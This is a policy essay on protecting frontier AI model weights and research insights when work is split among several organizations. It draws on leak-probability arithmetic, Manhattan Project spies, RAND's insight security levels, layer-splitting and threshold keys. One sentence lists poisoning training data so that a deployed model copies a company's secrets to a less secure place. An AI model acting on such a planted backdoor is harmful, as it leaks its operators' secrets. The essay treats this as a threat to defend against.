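Splitting a security budget among more organizations can make each one easier to break into. The 5% figure assumes that an organization is equally hard to break into however many others there are. If a government instead divides a fixed budget equally, and each organization's chance of a break-in, q, rises in proportion as its share shrinks, then q is 5% for one organization, 15% for three and 50% for ten. The overall leak risk for 200 people becomes 22%, 50% and almost 100%. This rule overstates the risk for large companies, which pay for their own protection, but it may be about right for universities and start-ups that depend on grants. After its security review in April 2026, Anthropic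 moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, more engineers than many start-ups have.

Giving every organization its own 5% risk assumes that each one is attacked. If an attacker can mount only one operation a year and the ten organizations are equally secure, the total risk stays at 22%. In practice, they won't be equally secure. Suppose three organizations hold the same weights, and a thief's chances of breaking in are 2%, 5% and 20%. The total risk for 200 people is 26% if the thief picks an organization at random and 35% if the thief picks the weakest, even if the other two are impregnable. A government that shares one model among several organizations should therefore spend the most on securing the weakest, or not give it the weights at all.

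If each developer has its own model, breaking into the least secure laboratory yields only that laboratory's model, which may be well behind the best one. Separate developers are safer in this respect than several holders of the same weights.

### One large project or several smaller ones

The research group Forethought argues that a single project may not be easier to protect than several. Some attack surface grows with the number of projects, such as the number of security systems that could fail, while some grows with total size, such as the number of people and buildings. A single project much larger than all the projects it replaced combined could therefore be easier to steal from.

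In the online discussion of the paper, one reader thought this was the wrong comparison. The reader argued that, for a fixed amount of staff and money, merging should reduce the attack surface because security staff would have to check one set of software libraries rather than three slightly different ones. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the paper, replied with a hypothetical example in which the government merges three laboratories of 100 employees each to beat China and spends heavily on the new project, which has 1,000 staff.

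If every employee can reach the weights, p = 0.1% and q = 5% give the three laboratories a 36% chance of a leak in a year and the single project a 65% chance. Merging the laboratories' 300 people into one project without hiring anyone would give a 30% chance. So Hadshar and the reader were both right about the cases they had in mind. A merged project is less likely to leak than the three laboratories until about 400 people can reach the weights.

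But most employees don't need that access. If only one in ten has it, the three laboratories have a 17% chance of a leak and the project with 1,000 staff has a 14% chance, so the project is now less likely to leak. The risk depends much less on a project's size than on how many of its people can copy the file. Dividing the work into compartments is one way to keep that number small.

Forethought also argued that a single project might provoke more serious and earlier attacks, leaving less time to build defences. In the formula, more serious attacks raise q. Three organizations at 5% each have a 14% chance of at least one break-in, so one project with the same staff stays safer unless the provocation nearly triples q. That is a large increase, but it is possible if a state makes the project its top intelligence target.

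Another reader objected that the incentive to steal a model depends on how capable it is, not on who built it, so at any given level of capability, a central project with better security should be less likely to lose its weights. The response was that merging the developers might lead China to conclude that AGI matters more than anything else and that the United States means to dominate it, and so to try harder to steal a model no better than a private company's. Forethought therefore replaced the word "incentive" with "motivation". The reader's point still seems strong to me for private thieves, who have little reason to care whether a government or a company owns the weights.

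Hadshar and the first reader also disagreed about timing. The reader thought an early theft would do less harm, because early models are neither dangerous in themselves nor able to automate AI research. Hadshar was not confident that strong security would exist before the models became dangerous. Anthropic's experience gives her worry some support. In early April 2026, the company decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences and that Mythos was already capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

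Several projects can also become more secure without merging. Forethought suggested that the government could provide strong security to all of them, or require the companies to pay for it themselves, which they might accept because so much money is at stake. Research could also make strong security cheaper. Each of these would lower q at every site. In the table, going from one organization to ten adds 29 percentage points of risk at q = 5%, but 7 at q = 1%.

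Forethought's conclusion depends on who is trying to steal the weights. Merging would probably make weights harder to steal, which would reduce proliferation to criminals, terrorists and smaller states. China is among the most capable attackers and has the strongest motive, which a merger might strengthen. One reader pointed out that better security makes theft harder for China as well. Hadshar agreed, but thought the extra difficulty would deter China less than others, and that fear of losing the race could outweigh it. Merging is therefore more promising against weaker thieves than against China. A distributed programme could get some of the same protection by giving weights only to performers that can already keep weaker thieves out, and letting the rest use the model through an interface.

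## The Manhattan Project: secrecy, contractors and spies

People who want one central AI project usually have in mind the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs with British and Canadian help. It had a single leadership but used several hundred government, university and company sites, according to the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*. Leslie Groves, the Army general in charge, set its pace and priorities. Nobody could travel between sites without his permission, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

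### The workforce and the contractors

In late 1942 the bomb existed mostly on paper. By mid-1944 the project's workforce had peaked at 125,310 employees. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) takes this figure from a once-secret personnel report, which also lists about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Construction crews at Hanford turned over at an average of 20% a month. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, estimated that about half a million people, or one American in 250, worked on the bomb before the end of the war.

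Most Manhattan Project workers built or ran factories at two sites. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, and Hanford in Washington State made plutonium. Los Alamos in New Mexico, where scientists designed the bombs, had a couple of thousand people at most. Du Pont built and ran Hanford, whose construction camp housed 50,000 people at its peak. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee Eastman ran the electromagnetic plant. The engineering firm Kellex designed the gaseous diffusion plant there, and Union Carbide ran it.

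Nobody knew which method of enriching uranium would work best, so the government built three plants, each using a different process. Gaseous diffusion proved far superior, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a congressional study. The project thus protected itself against a technical failure without rival leaderships. It was less protected against accidents. In March 1945 a Japanese balloon bomb hit a power line in the north-west, and the surge briefly shut down all three Hanford reactors.

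Vetting such a workforce was difficult. The Army did the vetting, and it could not hold up the work until every check was finished. The FBI had no responsibility for investigating the project's staff until 1947, according to the Joint Committee, although AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) credits it with rigorous background checks on all of nearly 129,000 people.

### Compartments

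Groves called compartmentalizing knowledge "the very heart of security". The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* quotes his rule that each person should know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". RAND recommends compartmentalizing AI secrets on the same principle.

Groves applied the rule to contractors as well as individuals. His staff split up the plant blueprints so that no one could learn much about the whole project. Suppliers were not allowed to make and assemble equipment in the same place, and plant managers divided their orders for raw materials among several firms. Inspectors checked how contractors stored documents and recruited staff, and even read their stock registration statements.

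Most workers knew only what went on at their own site, and they generally did not know what their plant was making. Managers at the electromagnetic plant gave employees a plausible but false explanation of the process and its product.

The rule also kept out most of the people who would normally oversee a programme of this size. Groves applied it to members of Congress, and at first the project drew on money Congress had already given the War Department. When the project needed at least $600 million for a single year, that money was no longer enough, so officials briefed three House leaders in February 1944 and four senators in June. Most other members voted for the money without knowing its purpose. One who objected, Albert Engel of Michigan, asked in February 1945 to inspect the sites, and in May he and four colleagues spent two days at Oak Ridge. This secrecy helped protect the bomb, but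 it would also have helped anyone inside the project who wanted to misuse it.

Scientists complained that compartments slowed them down. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the project could have had bomb-grade uranium 18 months earlier if compartments hadn't separated people who each held part of the answer. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, comparing the policy to working with "three hands tied behind your back". Groves thought compartments made people more efficient by keeping them on their own jobs. Nobody can test Szilard's figure, but a delay of even a few months would have been serious in wartime.

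### The exception at Los Alamos

Groves first planned to put the Los Alamos scientists in uniform. He dropped the plan because many of the people J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, wanted to recruit refused to work under military rule. Oppenheimer accepted tight controls around the site in return for free discussion inside it.

By June 1943 Oppenheimer had let anyone read written material that would help their work, and he set no rules on conversation beyond asking people to think before speaking. Scientists met at a weekly colloquium to discuss the laboratory's problems. Groves complained that the scientists talked too much about the project as a whole, and Oppenheimer replied that the meetings raised morale. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, the two men compromised by admitting scientists to the colloquium but excluding technicians. Groves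 still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at the other main sites, although Los Alamos needed that information.

The outer controls were strict. A fence nine and a half feet high surrounded the technical area, and a second fence enclosed the whole community. From December 1943, censors read personal mail, and for at least the first year, residents could leave the area only in emergencies. But inside, scientists were careless about locking up papers, and night patrols confiscated about thirty documents a week.

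Groves also took security risks with people he needed. An Army investigator reported in June 1943 that Oppenheimer might still have Communist connections. Three weeks later, Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance, calling him "absolutely essential to the project".

### The known spies

Historians now know of at least six people who passed the project's secrets to the Soviet Union while working inside it or its Canadian branch.

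| Spy | Site | Position | Publicly exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Nunn May | Montreal, with visits to Chicago | British physicist | 1946 |
| Klaus Fuchs | New York, Los Alamos | Physicist in the British mission | 1950 |
| David Greenglass | Los Alamos | Army machinist | 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Los Alamos | Junior physicist | 1995 |
| George Koval | Oak Ridge; Dayton, Ohio | Army radiation safety officer | 2007 |
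| Oscar Seborer | Oak Ridge, Los Alamos | Army technician | 2019 |

The 1951 congressional study therefore identified only half of them. It also counted Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, without proof that he had spied.

**Klaus Fuchs** had the widest access. The British government vouched for him although it had known since 1941 that Gestapo reports described him as a Communist, and the Americans accepted its word without making their own inquiries. He worked on gaseous diffusion in New York in 1944, then joined the theoretical division at Los Alamos, where nobody withheld anything about the weapons from him. He gave the Soviet Union the theory of the diffusion process, a sketch of the bomb with its main dimensions, and an account of implosion, which uses ordinary explosives to squeeze nuclear material until it detonates. He also passed on early ideas for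 the hydrogen bomb.

American code-breakers exposed Klaus Fuchs by deciphering a wartime Soviet message. The FBI and British intelligence identified him in August 1949, according to AFSA (1950), the US armed forces' code-breaking agency. He confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison (London Review of Books, *Klaus Fuchs*). Four days after Fuchs signed his confession, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) leaves open whether the confession affected that order, but says the case undoubtedly influenced Truman's next one.

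Theodore Hall was 19 when he decided to give secrets to the Soviet Union. His data on implosion supplemented and confirmed what Fuchs sent, which was useful because the Soviets feared a trick. The decoded messages identified him too, and by the 1950s the FBI had a good idea of what he had done. According to *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015), the FBI never had enough evidence for a solid case, partly because Hall had used a different courier from Fuchs and Greenglass. The public learned about him only when the government released the messages in 1995.

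**David Greenglass** made moulds for the explosive lenses that drive an implosion bomb's blast inward. He had no scientific training, and the colloquium rules excluded technicians, yet he picked up information far beyond his duties. He gave the courier Harry Gold sketches, written descriptions and a list of possible recruits, but couldn't supply a formula for the lenses when a Soviet official asked for one. Fuchs's description of Gold led the FBI to him in May 1950, and Gold led the FBI to Greenglass a month later. The Joint Committee ranked Greenglass as the least damaging of the four people it studied.

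**George Koval** was an American-born officer of the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence agency. The US Army drafted him and sent him to Oak Ridge in 1944 to monitor radiation, a job that took him all over the complex. In June 1945 he moved to Dayton, where a laboratory was developing the polonium initiator that sets off the chain reaction in an implosion bomb. He passed on details of both places, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval* quotes the nuclear historian Robert Norris, who called the posting "just a lucky hit for the GRU". Koval returned to Moscow in 1948. The FBI started looking for him in 1954, and the public learned his name when Vladimir Putin honoured him in 2007.

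Historians know the least about **Oscar Seborer**. Klehr and Haynes (2019) pieced his case together in *Project SOLO and the Seborers* from FBI files and notes on Soviet archives. In 1955, four years after Seborer left the country, an intermediary told an FBI informant that he had handed over the bomb's "formula". But according to a 1947 Soviet message, his group had hardly been used.

The project's own security officers caught none of the six. A defector from the Soviet embassy in Ottawa exposed May, and code-breaking, confessions or later FBI investigations exposed the others. So the size of a project's security force is a poor measure of how well it will find spies.

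### Contractors or the centre

Four of the roughly 2,000 people at Los Alamos were spies over about two years. That is about one person in a thousand per year, 500 times the rate of convicted thieves among Google's employees. Most people at Los Alamos did not know how to build a bomb, so the rate among those who did may have been higher. Los Alamos National Laboratory judges Fuchs its most damaging wartime spy "by far".

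The factories had far more workers but fewer known spies. The Joint Committee estimated that only a few hundred of about 200,000 people in the three countries' programmes could have given the Soviet Union sweeping information of vital importance. Soviet intelligence apparently concentrated on these people and paid little attention to ordinary employees. Koval was an exception, but his case helps to explain the pattern because his safety job let him see more of the plants than most Oak Ridge workers could.

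Information also leaked from the university laboratories. From 1942, employees of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley passed information to Communist Party members, who took it to the Soviet consulate in San Francisco. Investigators broke up that group, but another leak followed within about a year. In Chicago, a Soviet agent had obtained considerable technical information by the time the FBI discovered him in April 1944. One of the workers the Chicago laboratory dismissed, a reserve officer, took highly classified papers to a posting in northern Canada, and security officials later recovered them.

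The worst leaks therefore came mainly from the centre, but Fuchs is a partial exception. He learned about gaseous diffusion in New York, before he reached Los Alamos, and making the nuclear material was by far the larger part of building a bomb. Wellerstein thinks histories of the spies overstate the importance of Los Alamos and understate that of Oak Ridge.

Stricter compartments at Los Alamos might have reduced what Hall and Greenglass learned, but they would have been less effective against Fuchs, whose work required a broad understanding of the bomb. The lesson for AI depends on what each organization receives. A company that supplies one component is much like an Oak Ridge contractor, but one that holds a complete frontier model is more like Los Alamos.

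### How much time the Soviet Union saved

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Estimates of how much sooner this was because of the spies vary widely:

- Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, put the gain from Fuchs at one to two years, according to the 1950 newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*.
- The Joint Committee put the gain from Fuchs, Pontecorvo, May and Greenglass at 18 months or more.
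- William Laurence, a *New York Times* science writer, thought it was at least three years and possibly ten.
- The historian David Holloway, writing after Soviet archives began to open, cited estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995). That implies a gain of about one and a half to three years.

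The committee supported its figure by asking how far ahead the American project would have been if it had known early in the war what the Soviet Union knew by the end of 1945. This is a rough method, and the committee did not know about Hall, Koval or Seborer. Holloway's evidence is better, but it still concerns a hypothetical Soviet programme without espionage.

Wellerstein doubts that anyone can put a reliable number on how much the Soviet programme gained from espionage. Soviet scientists did not fully trust the stolen information and repeated all the work themselves. They had some intelligence about producing nuclear material, but had to work out most of that process on their own. But Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, wrote that the intelligence let his team skip very labour-intensive stages of research. He couldn't tell his colleagues where it came from, so he suggested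 promising ideas in meetings and let them do the research.

The intelligence also had little effect at first because Soviet leaders were slow to act on it. Lavrentii Beria, the secret police chief, suspected that the reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money. Stalin gave the programme all the resources it needed only after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By 1950 the CIA estimated that as many as 460,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb.

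### Bomb secrets and model weights

Fuchs could give the Soviets a bomb design, but not plants like those at Oak Ridge for producing fissile material. His secrets were closer to algorithmic insights than to model weights, so estimates of how much the Soviets gained from them are a poor guide to the damage from a stolen weights file.

The Manhattan Project also faced espionage from fewer sources than AI developers, who have to worry about several states, criminal groups and commercial rivals. In early 1944 the project's leaders reported finding no Axis espionage against it, and the Soviet Union is the only country known to have penetrated it. Most of the known atomic spies were Communists helping a wartime ally, and Greenglass received only $850 for his secrets, whereas Linwei Ding, the engineer who stole Google's files, wanted to build a company.

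Wartime isolation would be hard to repeat. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that he expected top engineers to join a start-up if a government project required them to live in rural North Dakota. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, replied that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups working directly on the frontier models.

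## Dividing frontier AI work so that no performer holds all of it

Most of the Manhattan Project's contractors could not have built a bomb from what they knew, and the worst leaks came from the laboratory where scientists put the pieces together. A government could divide frontier AI work the same way, giving each performer a part that is of little use alone. The most detailed plan for dividing AI secrets is the RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, but it concerns a single company, which can impose rules on all its staff. Common rules would be harder to impose across separate organizations, and a finished model combines most of their work in one file.

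### How RAND studied the theft of insights

RAND's July 2026 report draws on 20 experts, ten of whom met in person in May 2025 and ten of whom took part remotely. It also uses interviews with eight experts and a literature search. The 20 experts judged which of five classes of attacker could use each method of theft, and how well various defences would work. The weakest class is roughly one person with a few days and $1,000, and the strongest is roughly 1,000 specialists with several years and $1 billion. Only one of the 20 was an expert in AI research, so the study is better evidence about what attackers could do than about how much the defences would slow researchers.

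Of the 44 attack methods, 38 come from RAND's earlier list for model weights. The six new ones include learning secrets from former employees, drawing them out of researchers in friendly conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and spying on offices from inside or outside the building. Another is poisoning training data so that a model, once in use, copies the company's secrets to a less secure place.

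The experts rated human sources as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. This rating is a judgement, not a measurement, and it fits some human methods better than others. Planting a trained candidate in a job takes money and patience, but a former employee may give away a secret without realizing it is secret. A company can stop an amateur from copying terabytes of weights far more easily than it can stop him from talking to someone who recently left.

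From SL2 upwards, a company stores its weights only on servers. No similar rule works for insights, because the same training recipe can exist as code, as an internal document and in the memories of the people who wrote it. The most valuable insights are not always the hardest to steal. The attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is simple enough to leak in an overheard phone call. An AI coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may also suggest one team's secret method to another team.

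RAND proposes five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), with compartments becoming stricter as the levels rise. The levels correspond to the same five classes of attacker as RAND's security levels for weights, and each includes the measures of the levels below it. A company can choose a high level for its weights and a lower one for its insights if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

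### Dr. Chen's question

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary company whose training team has a recipe that needs much less computing power than competitors' methods. Dr. Chen, on the data team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data so that her team can decide which data to prioritize.

With no compartments, one employee pastes the whole training recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and another downloads it to her laptop. ISL1 adds ordinary security, such as encrypted messages and a second login step, but she can still open the training team's files and read the recipe, as can a thief who steals any employee's login.

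**ISL2** limits the files to people who need them. Dr. Chen's request goes through her manager to the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. Someone who broke into her account would get the data team's material and the summary, but not the recipe. This takes little of researchers' time, but it depends entirely on managers' judgement, and a manager trying to help could send too much.

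**ISL3** formalizes the habit. Each compartment has a codeword, a list of authorized people and its own confidentiality agreement. A researcher on the training team sends the data team a summary that leaves out the techniques. The channel logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between the two compartments. A thief who takes over the data team's entire system gets only that summary of the training team's work, and requests to many compartments would attract attention. Researchers have to give up personal devices and USB drives for this work and accept background checks, random inspections and software that monitors for unusual behaviour.

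**ISL4** gives each compartment separate encryption keys. Two people on the training team must approve Dr. Chen's request, and her copy of the summary carries a unique marker that would identify it if it leaked. Software also tracks any document she bases on the summary and limits where she can send it. A thief with full control of the data team's servers would have no help decrypting the training team's files, but could presumably still read the summary. Researchers face much tighter restrictions at this level. They need approval for foreign travel, must report relationships that could expose them to pressure, and are searched when they leave secure areas. They can work remotely only from approved fixed locations, and the company reviews papers and social media posts that might touch on sensitive work. Developers who handle sensitive insights can't use outside companies' AI coding assistants.

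**ISL5** puts the two teams in separate isolated buildings. Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on the training team, so her request goes through administrators who can't see technical content. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it over on a storage device with two people present. A spy on the data team can reach only that team's secrets, so an attacker needs a separate operation for each compartment. Nobody works remotely, and staff may have to live on site. Only people with one country's security clearance can see certain insights, which would exclude many foreign researchers.

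Dr. Chen receives much the same summary at every level from ISL2 to ISL5. The higher levels mainly make it harder for anyone to get more than a summary, and they make her wait longer for it. Her question is easy to handle this way because it has a short answer and she knows whom to ask. If a training run failed and nobody knew whether the data or the recipe was at fault, she might not know what to request. RAND acknowledges that ISL5 is especially difficult for AI research because researchers often need to combine insights from several fields.

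The experts largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2, which resemble good industry practice. They disagreed about the higher levels, mostly over whether the added security was worth the cost. Ordinary cybersecurity specialists doubted the value of measures like soundproofing and radio shielding, while people from the intelligence world mostly considered them essential for defending against states. RAND thinks companies might need government help to reach ISL4 or ISL5, and that preparing the buildings and vetting staff could take years.

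### Dividing the work between organizations

At ISL5 the compartments are already almost separate organizations, with their own buildings, staff and suppliers. A government could go further and assign the compartments to different performers, dividing the work at any of several points.

**Data.** One performer could collect and clean the training data and deliver it to another, which would learn what is in the data but not necessarily how the first performer made it. Organizations that can't share their data, such as hospitals, could use federated learning, in which each trains a shared model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model. This keeps the data private but gives every participant a copy of the model, so it doesn't suit a programme that needs to protect the weights. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, federated learning also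 produces less accurate models than training in one place, and communication between participants can take up most of the training time.

The survey describes a simpler alternative, in which the organizations send encrypted data to protected hardware that releases only the finished model. In another method, from *PC-MoE* (2025), the parties share only some layers of the model. In a test on ten questions from each of three datasets, an attacker who could see the training signals for those layers recovered between 2% and 8% of the words and no two words in sequence. The test measured how well the method protects data, which doesn't help much if the secret is the model.

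**Pretraining and later training.** One performer could train the base model on a huge body of text, and another could turn it into a useful assistant or agent. The later methods are worth separating because they can greatly improve a model at low cost, and a small group can apply them to a public model. But if the second performer receives the weights, it ends up holding the finished model. If it sends its training material to the first performer instead, the first performer sees much of its method. Protected hardware might avoid both outcomes if both performers trust whoever runs it.

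Evaluation is the easiest part to separate, because an outside tester can learn a lot by sending questions to a model that stays on the developer's machines. Tests that examine the model's internal workings are an exception, since they usually require access to the weights.

**Serving.** A company that runs a model for customers normally has all of the model's weights in its machines' memory, so giving this work to a separate company adds another holder of the weights. Protected hardware could reduce the risk. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Andrew Miller, 2026) describes chips that sign a certificate of the exact code they are running, which customers can check before sending a prompt. AI companies are adopting this technique to hide prompts from the operator, and it could also hide weights. Protected hardware doesn't guarantee good security, though. The marketplace OpenRouter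 disconnected three hosting companies after a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to find out who misused them, and the three apparently included one that runs only on protected hardware. The incident doesn't show that the hardware itself failed.

Data preparation and model testing can therefore be separated effectively from the rest of frontier development. Dividing the stages in between is less effective, for three reasons.

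Someone has to integrate the work. The people who work out why a model is weak at mathematics, or decide what the next one should look like, need to know about the data, the training recipe and the test results. A programme can keep this group small but can't do without it, and foreign spies would concentrate on it as Soviet intelligence concentrated on Los Alamos.

The finished weights also embody most of what the separate performers did, so a thief who copies them doesn't need to steal the parts. Weights can even reveal some of the methods used to make them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, which is one reason RAND treats protecting weights as the foundation for protecting insights. Dr. Chen's company could follow every ISL5 rule for its recipe and still lose much of its value if someone stole the weights from one badly guarded server.

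Staff who change employers can also undermine the division. At ISL5 a company can make someone wait before moving between compartments, but it can't stop a rival from hiring them. An engineer who leaves the data contractor for the training contractor soon knows both parts, without anyone stealing a document. A government could write waiting periods into its contracts, but these would seriously restrict people's careers, and California generally refuses to enforce noncompete agreements. Confidentiality agreements are easier to impose, but they work poorly when people don't recognize that what they know is secret.

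### Training a model that nobody holds whole

Researchers have found a way to divide the weights themselves among organizations, but when several organizations train a model together over the internet, each usually holds a full copy. Each participant trains its copy on different data and regularly combines the results with the others. Lidin and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion weights this way, and anyone with suitable machines could join. The programme then has many backups, but a thief could steal the whole model from any participant.

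The other way is to cut the model into consecutive blocks of layers and give each participant one block. Data passes through the blocks in order, so no participant needs the full model. But a participant who keeps leaving and rejoining under new names might collect all the blocks over time. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence against this, designed for Pluralis Research, a company that wants contributors to own shares of the models they help train. Those shares would be worth little if one contributor could obtain the whole model.

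The defence uses some simple algebra. Suppose V is the last table of weights in one participant's block and U is the first table in the next participant's block. At the boundary, the model uses only the product V × U. The two participants choose a random table T that has an inverse, T⁻¹, and change their weights as follows:

V becomes V × T, and U becomes T⁻¹ × U

The product is still V × U, because T × T⁻¹ cancels out, so the model's answers stay the same. The participants then throw T away and repeat the process with a new one, for example every 30 seconds. If a thief copies V today and U tomorrow, multiplying the two copies won't give the original product.

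In the tests, 10,000 such changes barely affected the performance of two language models with about half a billion and a billion weights. The changes added about 3% to the time and 10% to the memory the models needed to answer queries, and 1.6% to the time needed to train smaller models. A thief who had collected every block, all scrambled differently, still needed at least 60% as much computing as it would take to train the model from scratch.

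That last figure is reassuring if the thief is a participant with a few machines, but less so if it is a state, which could cover the 60% and would save the other 40%. Nobody has measured the figure for a frontier model, and a better attack could lower it. Long and colleagues ran their tests in simulations on a single machine, and assumed that most participants are honest and that the code and training data could be public. Their method therefore hides the weights but not the insights, which RAND's compartments hide. A government programme would probably need both.

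A scrambled, divided model is also harder to oversee. No one can inspect or disable the complete weights, as Long and colleagues acknowledge, so every holder would have to cooperate to test the model's internal workings. They suggest having several participants monitor its behaviour together. Dividing the weights also makes it harder for a holder to misuse the model alone.

Public training runs show that splitting a model into blocks works at a modest scale. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists three runs over the internet. The first, in September 2025, trained a model with 7.5 billion weights on more than 1,700 consumer-grade chips. The second, in May 2026, trained a model with 8 billion weights on far more text, and a test with 13 billion weights followed in September. A snapshot of the May run on Pluralis' dashboard shows that the company supplied 92% of the computing power and that the chips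 were about half as efficient as those in a comparable run in one data centre. With that share, Pluralis could easily have held every block, so the run is weak evidence that a group can train a model without any member having all of it.

Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports a much larger model, with 100 billion weights in 16 blocks on 48 chips spread over five American data centres. It trained at about 65% of the speed of a normal data centre. Macrocosmos, the developer, stopped the run after only two days to save money, and outsiders could not join. When the company opened an earlier and smaller system to anyone in June 2025, it collapsed almost immediately from overload and attacks. The company's later progress is impressive, but the controlled test gives little evidence of how the system would cope with hostile participants.

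Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (December 2025) found that the largest models from decentralized training over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing power than frontier models. According to the paper, training at frontier scale this way is technically feasible, but the groups doing it are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. The Decentralization Research Center's *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (October 2026) also found that frontier-scale training was still concentrated.

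A government would have an easier task in some respects, because it could divide a model among three performers with large data centres and fast links instead of thousands of volunteers. But it couldn't simply copy the volunteers' system, in which a computer assigns blocks at random and each participant has a tiny share of the machines. If three performers each supplied a third of the machines for a model with ten blocks and three copies of each, a given performer would receive all ten blocks within any three rounds about 77% of the time. So each performer would have to keep the same blocks permanently. The links would also need protection, because neighbours pass T between them each time they change it, and a spy who recorded every T could undo the scrambling.

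### Splitting a key instead of the model

A programme can also encrypt the whole model and divide the key, using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. To let any two of three people recover the key, the programme treats it as a number, draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number, and gives each person one point on the line. Any two people can combine their points to redraw the line and read off the key, but one point alone reveals nothing, because lines through it cross the axis at every possible number. Curves with more bends let a programme require three, four or more people.

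RAND recommends threshold keys of this kind for a company's most sensitive secrets, starting at ISL3. Researchers have also applied the idea to the updates that participants send while training a model together. In *PDLRecover* (2025), an attacker has to compromise at least a set number of participants to reconstruct an update.

Each performer could store the encrypted model weights and one share of the key. If the performer that runs the model fails, the others can combine their shares and restore it. However, a model normally has to be decrypted to run, so the full weights exist on somebody's machines during use. Cryptographic methods can compute on data that stays encrypted or divided, but Long and colleagues consider them too resource-intensive at this scale. Threshold keys are therefore much more useful for backups than for a model in daily use.

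### Theft or a stalled programme

Suppose a programme has three performers, and thieves have an independent 20% chance of breaking into each over the programme's lifetime. If each performer holds a full copy of the model, one break-in is enough to steal it, so the chance of losing it is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If each holds a different third, and the model is useless without all three, thieves have to break into every performer, and the chance is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

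Now suppose that each performer also has a 10% chance of dropping out, perhaps because it goes bankrupt, quarrels with the government or suffers a fire. If each performer holds a full copy, the programme loses the model only if all three drop out, a chance of 0.1%. If each holds a third, the programme stops when any one drops out, a chance of 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Compared with full copies, division cuts the risk of theft by a factor of about 60 but raises the risk of a stall by a factor of 270.

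These probabilities are invented, and the calculation assumes that break-ins and departures are independent. But the programme doesn't have to choose between the two extremes:

| Arrangement | Thieves get the whole model | Programme loses the use of it |
|---|---|---|
| One performer holds everything | 20% | 10% |
| Three performers each hold a full copy | 49% | 0.1% |
| Three performers each hold a necessary third | 0.8% | 27% |
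| Any two of three performers have it all between them | 10% | 2.8% |
| Any three of five performers have it all between them | 6% | 0.9% |
| One performer runs it, and any two of three can unlock an encrypted backup | 23% | 1.9% |

Requiring any two of three performers is better for both security and resilience than relying on one. To split the weights this way, a programme could cut the model into three parts and give each performer a different pair. But a thief who broke into one performer would get two thirds of the model, and might be able to train the missing third for much less than the cost of the whole. Five performers look better still, as long as the extra ones are as secure as the first three.

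The encrypted backup is the most practical option with current technology. Compared with a single holder, it adds about three percentage points to the risk of theft and cuts the risk of losing the model by about four fifths. The performer that runs the model is still by far the most likely source of a leak, so most of the security budget should go to securing that performer.

Shared weaknesses do more harm when performers each hold part of a model than when each holds a full copy. Suppose each performer's chance of a break-in is still 20%, but that now includes a 5% chance that a flaw in common software exposes all three at once. The risk of losing the whole model falls from 49% to 43% if each holds a full copy, but rises from 0.8% to about 5.4% if each holds a third. Performers that hold different parts of a model therefore have a stronger reason to use different suppliers. At ISL5, RAND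 would have even a single company's compartments buy from separate suppliers.

The 0.8% is also only the chance of losing everything. The chance that thieves get at least one third is still 49%. Division protects weights better than insights, because a third of a weights file is of little use without the rest, while a team that learns one of three training methods can apply it to its own models straight away.

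This gap widens over time. If each performer has a 20% chance of being broken into each year, a thief has about a 12% chance of collecting all three thirds within three years. Insights stolen in different years still fit together, provided they haven't become obsolete. If the thief had to break into all three performers in the same year, the chance over those three years would be 2.4%. Scrambling the weights at short intervals is meant to shrink that window to minutes.

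## The US defense industry: protecting secrets across thousands of contractors

Dividing secret work among organizations protects it only if each one can guard its own part. The Pentagon depends on about 200,000 private companies, roughly three quarters of them small, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit by GAO, which examines federal spending for Congress. Any AI programme would probably involve far fewer companies.

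Most of these companies never see anything classified. Many handle controlled unclassified information (CUI), which the government creates or commissions and which a law, regulation or policy requires people to protect, such as technical drawings of a weapon. In its rule *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the Department of Defense estimated that about 82,000 companies would handle CUI and another 139,000 would handle only routine contract information. The total is uncertain, as BDO's *Defense Contractors Face a New Reality*, a consultancy's summary of a 2025 rule, gives an estimate of nearly 230,000 for small firms alone.

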